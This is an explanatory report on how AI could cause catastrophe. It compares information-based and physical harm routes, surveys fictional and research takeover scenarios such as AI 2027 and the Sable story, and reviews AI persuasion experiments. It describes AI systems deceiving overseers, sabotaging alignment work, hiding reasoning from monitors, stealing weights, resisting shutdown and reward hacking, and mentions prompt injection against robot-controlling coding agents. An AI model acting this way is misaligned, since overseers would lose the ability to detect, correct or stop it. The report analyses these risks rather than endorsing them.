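# How AI could cause catastrophic harm: information-based and physical routes compared

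## What separates an information route from a physical one?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. Most of the debate concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code, and AI agents, which are language models with tools for carrying out tasks over many steps. These systems are software, and people disagree about how they would kill anyone. Some researchers expect the worst damage to come through weapons, pathogens and machines. For example, a model might help someone make a virus, or an agent might shut down a power grid. Others worry more about false information, manipulation and the loss of agreement on basic facts, and expect this damage sooner.

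Military planners drew a similar distinction before today's chatbots existed. The doctrine of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) divides the "information environment" into physical, informational and human or cognitive dimensions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Making Sense of the Information Environment*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes that environment by its effects on knowledge, beliefs and ultimately actions. The distinction has practical consequences. Lin (2021), a security researcher at Stanford University, told a US congressional subcommittee that in the campaign against the Islamic State, a brigadier general could approve a strike, while an information operation needed approval from at least a major general.

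### Where each route acts

An *information route* leads to harm by changing what people believe, trust or decide. Propaganda, forged evidence and false warnings work this way. A *physical route* acts on bodies or equipment without having to change anyone's mind. A pathogen or an armed drone can kill people whatever they believe. A *mixed route* needs both, as when a forged report convinces a government that an attack is under way and the government launches missiles.

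An information route can use true information as well as false. It often uses disinformation (false information that someone spreads on purpose) and misinformation (false information that spreads without that intent), but Lin defines information warfare by its intended influence on emotions, beliefs and behaviour, and a well-chosen true fact can have that influence too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy.

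The distinction matters for defence because an information route can fail at each person it passes through, since anyone can doubt, check or ignore the message. A virus can infect people whatever they believe. Mitchell (2021), in *Stanford’s Lin says new Aspen disinformation commission will wrestle with*, reports Lin's related point that cybersecurity mainly protects the computer, while defence against false information has more to do with protecting the human mind.

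### The hard cases

A chatbot that gives advice on a weapon belongs to the physical route, even though it produces only text, because the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. The person who asks already wants to do harm, and the text changes what they are able to do. Researchers call this gain *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available, such as a search engine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks the case into a hazard (a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death).

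A route is at least partly information-based if it has to change the mind of someone who was not already part of the plan. An attacker who reads and believes a chatbot's advice about a weapon was already part of the plan, so that route is physical. If the chatbot had talked the user into wanting the weapon, the route would be mixed.

Hacking is also physical, because malicious code acts on machines. *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations* lists targets at the high end of cyber conflict: the computers behind the electric grid or air traffic control, the records of large financial institutions, and weapons that miss because they have lost satellite positioning. Some of these cases are harder to classify. Many break-ins start with a fake email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The route is still physical if the attackers could just as well have exploited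 a software flaw, but it is mixed if they had no other way in. Altering bank records may also be a mixed route, since most of the damage may come once depositors stop trusting the bank.

Text can also steer a machine directly. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robot arms, includes attacks in which an adversary with no direct access to the agent plants instructions in material that the agent reads. This is also a physical route because the arm can move without the text changing any person's beliefs, even though the user is innocent and the planted text is a deception in the ordinary sense.

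A forged order to a soldier is a mixed route, because the soldier must believe the order is genuine and a weapon must then work. A route counts as mixed only when a belief sets off a weapon or a machine. If physical injury alone were enough, every information route that ends in death would count as mixed. People who ignore a flood warning because of something false they read are harmed through their own decision, with no weapon or machine in between, so this is an information route.

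### How large is a catastrophe?

Researchers and lawmakers have not agreed on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. *Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of about a million deaths or more. This is close to the physical threshold that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sets a far higher threshold, measured as a share of the world's population. A single bad accident could meet the far lower threshold in *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most powerful AI models, archived by AGORA.

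| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| AGORA (California law) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to intangible goods such as democratic norms |
| Chin | Widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order |
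| Grey and Segerie | Harm to roughly 10% of the world's population, with recovery still possible |

The California law also limits which causes count. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Mass persuasion is not on the list. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does include harmful manipulation, as one of its four systemic risks.

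Measures of harm other than deaths are somewhat suspect, because two risks with the same score may differ enormously in how many people die. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, false information could reach the top level by destroying democratic norms without killing anyone, while a pathogen could reach it through deaths alone. They concede that the criteria for a given level may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

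An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to steer its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay numerous and prosperous but lose all real influence over civilisation's direction. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Disempowerment fits that scheme badly because it could happen gradually and without mass deaths.

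Some authors use "existential" more loosely. Lin (2019), in *The existential threat from cyber-enabled information warfare*, called such warfare an existential threat in its own right because it could shatter the "logic, truth, and reality" on which democratic self-government rests. That loss would be grave, but democracies have collapsed and returned, so meeting the strict definition requires a further argument that the loss would be permanent.

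### From a harmful mechanism to a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path from a harmful event to the end of humanity as a chain. An initiating event does some damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and a catastrophe follows. For the outcome to be existential, preservation or recovery must fail too. They allow that stages can overlap or be absent. They mainly argue that every link needs its own evidence.

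Suppose malicious code cuts the power to one city. This initiating event is local at first. The harm spreads if the telephone network, water pumps and hospitals fail in turn for lack of electricity, or if other cities run the same vulnerable software and fail at the same moment. Intervention fails if engineers cannot restore power before people die in large numbers. Even then, the survivors may rebuild. A demonstration that an AI agent can write the code supports only the first link in this chain. The same limit applies to an experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions, and to a model that scores well on virology questions. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, doing better on an information task does not establish that anyone can carry out the laboratory work.

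They put the last step into a formula:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. With invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 99%, the first term is one in a thousand. The formula only organizes the probabilities and comes with no estimates of them. It shows how much an argument for extinction depends on recovery failing, and evidence about today's AI models has little bearing on whether recovery would fail. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which overlaps with what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, as opposed to the decisive risk of one abrupt disaster.

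The two routes often combine when people respond to a disaster. False emergency instructions or distrust of officials can leave a society unable to organise its equipment and experts, even if it still has both. False information can therefore make a containable physical disaster much larger without having caused it.

### Misuse, misalignment and drift

The route describes where harm acts, not who or what causes it. Grey and Segerie divide the causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. All three occur on both routes.

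In deliberate misuse, people use a system to cause harm, for example by producing propaganda or a pathogen. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it, so training it to follow instructions better does not prevent this. A misaligned system acts on its own and pursues something its makers did not intend. It might send false reports to the staff who supervise it or break into other computers, and neither requires consciousness or hatred of humans. In drift, no single person or system is responsible for the harm. Generated text might fill news feeds until readers stop trusting anything in them, or one utility after another might hand control to the same software without anyone noticing a flaw they now share.

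A *threat model* is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what would have to fail for it to happen. Chin avoids the term because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have no clear one. The broader definition here, which doesn't require an attacker, is more useful for comparing the routes because it can include drift.

### Four clocks

People who call one route faster than the other may be timing different things. A bicycle theft, for example, can be timed with four clocks. The *capability clock* runs until a suitable tool exists, such as a cordless grinder that can cut a good lock. The *preparation clock* measures how long the thief needs to buy one and choose a street. The *harm clock* runs from the first cut until the bicycle is gone, perhaps a minute. The *response clock* measures how long somebody has to stop him, though they can use that time only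 once they have noticed.

Each clock can shorten without the others. If the grinder goes on sale next year instead of in five years, the capability clock shortens, but the theft takes as long as before. A nearby shop shortens preparation, and a sharper disc shortens the cut. A silent grinder cuts no faster, but it leaves less time to respond because passers-by don't notice it. The chance to respond can shrink even when the harm takes longer. A thief who lets acid eat through the lock overnight needs hours, but the owner is asleep the whole time.

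The same confusion is easy with AI. A forged video may take an afternoon to make and a new pathogen many months, but that compares only preparation times. Chin lists "high velocity" among the features that the European code uses to identify systemic risks, but the phrase alone could refer to either the preparation or the harm that follows.

American law's treatment of false information has long depended partly on whether there is time to respond to it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence" if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, and that only an emergency can justify repression. Lin, who quoted him to Congress, argued that the volume and speed of modern information have left people far less time for that kind of reflection.

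Institutions also have limited time to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki call it *control lag* when the time between important changes to AI systems in use is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. The lag does not guarantee failure, because existing restrictions may cover a change and a developer can postpone a release. The California law in AGORA's archive gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those deadlines suit harm that builds over days or weeks, but both would be too late if a government acted on a false warning within the hour.

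## How do takeovers in fiction differ from the scenarios researchers write?

In most fictional takeovers, a machine gets hold of weapons and uses them, whereas in most researchers' scenarios an AI system first earns people's trust and uses weapons late or never. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because some films have plots that depend on forged information, and one of the best-known research scenarios ends with drones killing the survivors of a plague.

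In a takeover, an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains power that nobody else can take back. This can happen without killing anyone, so not every takeover is a catastrophe in the sense of a million deaths.

### Takeovers on stage and screen

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Its robots are artificial people of living tissue, which a factory on an island sells as workers and later as soldiers. A scientist at the factory secretly makes some of them more human, and these robots come to resent serving people who are weaker and less skilful than they are. They print leaflets calling on all robots to kill all humans, and the robots kill nearly everyone. They need to persuade only other robots, because governments have already armed them and people have given them nearly all the work. As a safeguard, the factory's directors think of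 making robots of different nations, who would be strangers to one another, but by then the revolt has begun.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain and seals it in so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, both machines launch missiles. From then on they rule by blackmail, which works because they will carry out their threats. Colossus was built to prevent war, and it takes over because it concludes that governing is the best way to do so, not because it hates anyone. It later detects the engineers' secret attempt to disarm the missiles during maintenance.

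In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war without seeking power. A teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into it and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer shows the game's Soviet attack on the real screens of the American air defence command, and officers prepare to retaliate. They hold back when bases shown as destroyed answer their calls. Up to this point the danger is a mixed route, since officers would have launched real missiles because of a false belief. The military had already removed the launch officers from the missile silos because too many of them refused to turn their keys in a test. The computer then tries to finish the game by working out the launch codes itself, which is a physical route, and stops only after running enough simulated wars to find that nobody wins.

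Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* (1984), needs almost no deception because it already controls the weapons. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains that its operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, so it fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill them. Robots then hunt the survivors for decades. One robot imitates a voice on the telephone to find its target, but Skynet took power without this kind of deception.

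The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) relies much more on information. Its villain is Samaritan, an AI that watches people through cameras and telephones. To get the government to connect Samaritan to the state's surveillance feeds, the people behind it secretly steer a violent anti-surveillance group, let the group take the blame for a bombing, and offer Samaritan as protection. Once connected, Samaritan interferes in elections, recruits agents who often don't know whom they work for, and sends some of them to kill its opponents.

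In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity first makes a Russian submarine's instruments show an attacker that doesn't exist, and the crew's own torpedo sinks the submarine. Later it imitates a colleague's voice over the radio and edits people out of camera footage. By *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the public no longer knows which reports to believe, and the Entity is taking over countries' nuclear arsenals one by one. It intends to destroy humanity and survive in a protected data vault.

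In the first four of these works, people hand over the weapons before anything goes wrong. This is less far-fetched than the skeletal metal robots. RAND, an American research institute, did conclude in a 2025 report that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's account of that report, adds that RAND said this could change if militaries build AI models into nuclear decisions or if the models gain unauthorised access.

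### Takeovers in research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided a takeover into four phases. First, researchers build a system that can do AI research. The system then improves itself until it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Next, it prepares in secret by hiding its abilities, talking or hacking its way out of confinement, and gathering money and computers. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps with tiny self-replicating machines that release poison everywhere at once. It might also kill people without attacking them, by building over the land they live on. Bostrom offered these weapons as illustrations and allowed for quieter means, such as capturing political processes. In his account, the system's final goal hardly matters, because more resources would help with almost any goal and human interference would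 get in the way.

The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a takeover that needs no weapon. A secretive team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus first earns money from small online jobs, then makes films, then designs products that a network of companies sells. The team uses the profits to set up news channels, which win trust through good reporting before they begin to change people's politics. Sympathetic politicians win elections in one country after another until the team effectively runs the world. Prometheus obeys throughout this version, so the story is about what a few people could do with such an AI. Tegmark later considers versions in which Prometheus escapes, including one in which it imitates a team member's dead wife to get his help.

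In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out to replace the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first part of his two-part account, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals that they can't. A system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he should. A police force that aims to reduce complaints may suppress them and hide its own failures. Each institution looks successful by its own measure while people slowly lose the ability to understand what is happening and change it, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

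Christiano's second part is more violent. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence would perform well in order to gain it, so training could favour such systems without anyone intending it. They would be useful and look harmless for as long as that helped them gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then cause a few failures, which would put other automated systems in conditions they had never met in training and make them fail too. Once human institutions could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep cooperating with them. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then find that the response depends on the same machines.

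### *AI 2027* and Sable

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these scenarios and has two endings. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at that research. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more reliably than it rewarded honesty. Agent-4 therefore wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It does not try to escape, because the company is about to let it design its own successor.

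The company nearly stops Agent-4. Agent-3, an older model that helps to monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their work on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), which suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into sabotaging that work. The company's human researchers write a memo explaining why they are concerned, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In the race ending, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, which branches off from the same point, people stay in control.

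In the race ending, Agent-5 wins over the committee, then Congress, the cabinet and the generals, mainly by giving excellent advice. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both sides take humans out of the loop and quickly build robot factories. The two AIs then negotiate a sham peace treaty that replaces them with a single successor, supposedly loyal to both countries. In mid-2030 the successor releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest.

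AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It suggests that Agent-5 would be much better at politics than the best lobbyist, but that the story would still work if it were only as good as a typical one. Officials are easier to persuade because they already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe, they are afraid of China, and its advice is good. Some of its claims may also be true, since both countries do end up with swarms of poisonous drones, so much of its influence relies on true information.

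The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, tells the story of an AI model called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells it chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic runs Sable, its new model, on 200,000 chips overnight to solve mathematical problems. During the run, Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's monitors can't recognise. It also repeats certain thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen them in every later copy. Galvanic is pleased with the mathematics, trains Sable on it, and sells the resulting model.

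The copies coordinate and steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run a version that nobody monitors. They befriend lonely people, run scams, take remote jobs with invented faces, bribe laboratory researchers and sabotage rival companies. Sable can't kill everyone yet, because nobody would be left to maintain its data centres. It designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. People need AI to find the cures, so they devote every available chip to Sable's public version. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots replace the missing workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. The new superintelligence builds molecular machines and probably kills the remaining humans. If it doesn't, they die anyway when its reactors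 boil the oceans or its solar collectors destroy their crops.

The table sets the eleven takeovers side by side. The last column lists chances that appear in the stories or follow directly from them.

| Work | Motive | First foothold | Persuasion or forgery | What kills or seizes control | Time taken | How humans could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Resentment of human masters | Jobs and armies that people gave to robots | Leaflets for other robots | Armed robots | Years of growing dependence, then a short revolt | Not arming robots |
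| *Colossus* | Preventing war | Official control of missiles | True threats | Nuclear missiles | Days to weeks | Keeping a way to switch it off |
| *WarGames* | Finishing a game | Official control of missiles | A simulated attack on real screens | Nuclear missiles, though none launch | Days | Checking with the bases, as they do; keeping officers in the silos |
| *The Terminator* and sequel | Self-preservation | Official control of weapons | Almost none | Nuclear war, then robots | An almost instant decision, then decades of war | Not connecting it to the missiles |
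| *Person of Interest* | Imposing order | Government surveillance feeds | A bombing blamed on others, rigged elections | Human agents | About two years | Refusing it the feeds |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Survival and domination | Computer networks | False sonar, voices and images | Nuclear arsenals, though agents stop it | Days for the last stage | Recovering its original code, as they do |
| Bostrom | Almost any goal | Its developers' computers | Talking its way out, hiding its abilities | Self-replicating weapons or construction | Open; possibly very short | Detecting its plans before it is strong enough |
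| Tegmark | The human team's plans | Online jobs, then media | News channels and political campaigns | Elected governments, with no killing | Years | Finding out who owned the companies |
| Christiano | Measurable targets, or a drive for influence | Useful work across the economy | Manipulation refined by trial and error | Gradual loss of control, or cascading failures | Probably years, with a possible sudden end | Depending less on brittle automation |
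| *AI 2027*, race ending | Growth and survival of Agent-4 | OpenBrain's research and security | Lobbying, advice and a sham treaty | Pathogens, then drones | Just under three years | Shelving Agent-4; accepting China's offer of a pause |
| Sable | Goals its makers didn't intend | Stolen weights on hacked or paid-for chips | Friendships, invented people, manufactured scandals | A virus, then molecular machines | Three years to superintelligence | Not releasing a model they couldn't read |

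### Information for position, weapons to finish

Only some researchers' scenarios use information to gain a position and physical means to complete the takeover. *AI 2027* and Bostrom's main version both follow this pattern. In Tegmark's story, the media campaign is the whole takeover and nobody dies. Christiano's slow version has no physical finish either, and in his fast version much of the destruction comes from automated systems breaking down, with no planned attack.

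The Sable story partly reverses the order, because a pathogen changes what governments decide and the information route follows from the physical one. Sable's virus kills a tenth of humanity, but it is meant to make the survivors dependent on Sable. People give Sable the world's chips because they are dying of the cancers the virus causes, and no lobbyist in the story gets as much for it.

The pattern also appears in fiction. *Mission: Impossible* goes from forged sonar to nuclear arsenals, and Samaritan moves from a staged atrocity to assassination. Fiction and research differ more clearly in whether the AI has a reason to wait. Skynet strikes as soon as its operators threaten it and apparently gives little thought to who will run the power stations. In the two 2025 scenarios, the AI needs human workers until it has robots to replace them, so it would destroy itself by killing everyone early.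 This is why both stories include a long period of preparation, and why the AI spends years being helpful.

In *AI 2027*, the AI's preparation removes people's chance to respond before the attack begins. *AI 2027* puts the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control at December 2027, about two and a half years before anyone dies. The pathogens then spread without symptoms, and once a spray triggers them the harm takes hours. Most of the time people had to stop the attack passed while they were enjoying new medicines and a booming stock market. Timing only the attack would leave out that period and make this look like an extremely fast physical route.

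The persuasion in these stories is mostly aimed at very few people. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to reassure one committee and then a few hundred officials. It doesn't flood the internet with lies, and the public even remembers earlier warnings of "massive disinformation" as fear-mongering because nothing of the kind had happened. Tegmark's story is the exception, since it uses news channels to reach the public. The scenarios are therefore better seen as stories about captured institutions, and they give little support to the idea that a public unable to agree on facts leads directly to mass death.

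Experiments have already produced small versions of some of the early steps. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a list of dangers for the Future of Life Institute, describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulation. It traded on a tip it had been told was illegal to use, then lied about it to its simulated manager. *AI 2027* cites a training run at OpenAI in which models cheated the grading system and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. These results make it believable that a system would deceive a supervisor, but they don't show that it could deceive a whole government for years or that its pathogen would work.

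### Robots and hostile motives

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their humanity, and hope for freedom from work but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then no longer need each other. They also hope for power over others but fear that the machines giving them this power will rise up. Only this last pair concerns takeover. The works came mainly from the English-speaking West, so the balance may well be different in other traditions.

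The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) that popular stories concentrate on AI with a body, usually a human-looking one, and tend towards utopia or disaster. People who picture a robot may overlook the dangers of AI without a body, such as a surveillance system or software that filters job applications.

The fictional works above only partly fit this description. Human-looking robots do the killing in *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*, while the other machines exist inside computers. Only the robots of *R.U.R.* clearly resent their makers. Skynet wants to avoid being switched off, the same motive that *AI 2027* gives Agent-4. But these six works were picked for their different mechanisms, so they probably make fiction look more varied than it is, and they can't refute a finding about hundreds of works.

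The research scenarios do break with the tradition by making hatred unnecessary. Agent-4 treats its written rules the way a chief executive might treat an annoying regulation. This difference affects how easily the AI can be detected, as well as how realistic the story is. A resentful robot might give itself away, as one in *R.U.R.* does when he announces that he wants to be a master. Agent-4's overseers have only odd test results, each with an innocent explanation.

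Fiction may also affect how AI systems behave. Language models learn partly from stories about AI, and *AI 2027* suggests that this helps explain why science-fiction tropes sometimes turn up in their behaviour. If so, *The Terminator* may influence models as well as give people a misleading picture of the risk. *AI 2027* mentions the idea only in passing and offers no experiment to test it.

### Are the researchers' scenarios just stories too?

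Researchers sometimes openly write fiction. Eisenpress points readers to an eight-minute film about AI and nuclear weapons that his institute produced, and to five short stories in an academic survey of catastrophic risks. Critics think the researchers' scenarios are fiction too. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are unsound and "sci-fi". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

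Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, because each added detail also has to come true. Suppose a scenario depends on ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty steps, it is about 1%. Yet a reader may well find the more detailed story more convincing, because it leaves fewer gaps.

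In *Resources for Part II*, notes on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices. They argue that many paths lead to the same place, so the ending can be predictable even when the route isn't. According to SuperSummary, they use the chess program Stockfish as a comparison, since almost anyone can predict that it will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

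*Why did you pick this setup?*, another of the notes, gives two examples. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy, without any breakthrough, until the systems could push humans aside if they coordinated. This second path is close to Christiano's. The note also says that the book's version was chosen partly because the near future is easier to write about, and that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. It suggests that readers who don't believe the story try writing a detailed one with a happy ending.

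The reply is right about probability, but it proves less than it seems to. The paths may all depend on the same condition, for instance that somebody builds an AI with harmful goals that is much more capable than all its opponents together. Call this condition S. For takeovers that need S:

P(takeover) = P(S) × P(at least one path works, given S)

If S has a 20% chance, and there is a 90% chance that at least one path works given S, the combined probability is 18%. Adding a hundred more paths can't raise it above 20%. The number of paths therefore matters a lot to people who already expect S and very little to people who doubt it. The chess comparison has the same weakness, because it assumes that the opponent is far stronger. Chess players also start with the same pieces, while an AI starts without factories, laboratories or an army.

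Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, raised this kind of problem with Sable. Galvanic's model becomes much more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once, through a technique that he doesn't think exists yet. Alexander considers this an extra assumption that happens to produce exactly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect: one AI that goes from safe to dangerous before anyone notices. He also found the plot needlessly dramatic. He is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*, which he praises as the "boring" alternative.

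Yudkowsky and Soares would probably deny that they sped anything up. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself. AI in Context later retold the story on video without the disputed technique. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the retelling made Sable more like a scaled-up version of current models, which reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, which is some evidence that the technique wasn't essential to it. It is weak evidence that events would end that way, because the people retelling the story already knew how it was supposed to end.

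Alexander calls the objection about long chains of assumptions reasonable, but thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within the next decade. He doesn't show the calculation behind this judgement. Christiano wrote in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that almost everything in it could be cut and some risk would remain.

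Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and isn't. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their charge that the story is unfalsifiable raises a real difficulty. If every detail of the Sable story can turn out wrong without counting against the ending, we will learn little from the next few years about whether the story was a good one. The dispute then has to move to the book's general arguments about goals and capability, where experiments might bear on some of the premises.

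*AI 2027* makes dated, numerical predictions so that people can check later who was right. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had also written a scenario in 2021 that got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That record is better than most forecasters', but it covers technology and policy and does not test the claim that an AI would deceive two governments and release a plague. *AI 2027* states that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the pace in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

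Because the scenario is so specific, critics can dispute individual steps. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned whether the plague would succeed. He noted that even the pessimistic "race" ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with medicine that good would presumably have better defences against pathogens too. This is a good objection if the defenders have their own AI systems, but in the race ending they don't, because the treaty has already replaced America's and China's leading systems with the one that releases the plague.

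## How well does AI change minds, in experiments and in real campaigns?

An AI that takes over by winning people's trust has to be good at persuasion. In experiments, the best current models persuade strangers in typed conversations better than champion debaters do. There is much weaker evidence that AI persuades people in real campaigns. American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements before the elections of November 2026, and many of the candidates who had this help lost. These findings are compatible because the experimenters paid people to spend a quarter of an hour with the AI, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention itself.

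### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't later pick whichever analysis looked best.

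In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then connected them at random to an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They typed back and forth for a median of 14 minutes and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final ratings of the persuaded group and the control group, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp means that persuasion raised average agreement from, say, 40 to 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

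To find good human persuaders, the team ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten statements, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
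|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

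The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The last row of the table compares debaters with the AI in the second experiment only, while the other rows pool several experiments. In the first experiment, the AI had led the same debaters by 6.0 pp, so the gap narrowed by about a third.

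None of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored above the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, scored four points below it. Each debater held only about twenty conversations per experiment, and the statistical method pulls estimates from such small samples towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional individual. But when Hackenburg and colleagues removed that adjustment, fewer people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

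Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

### Why the AI wins

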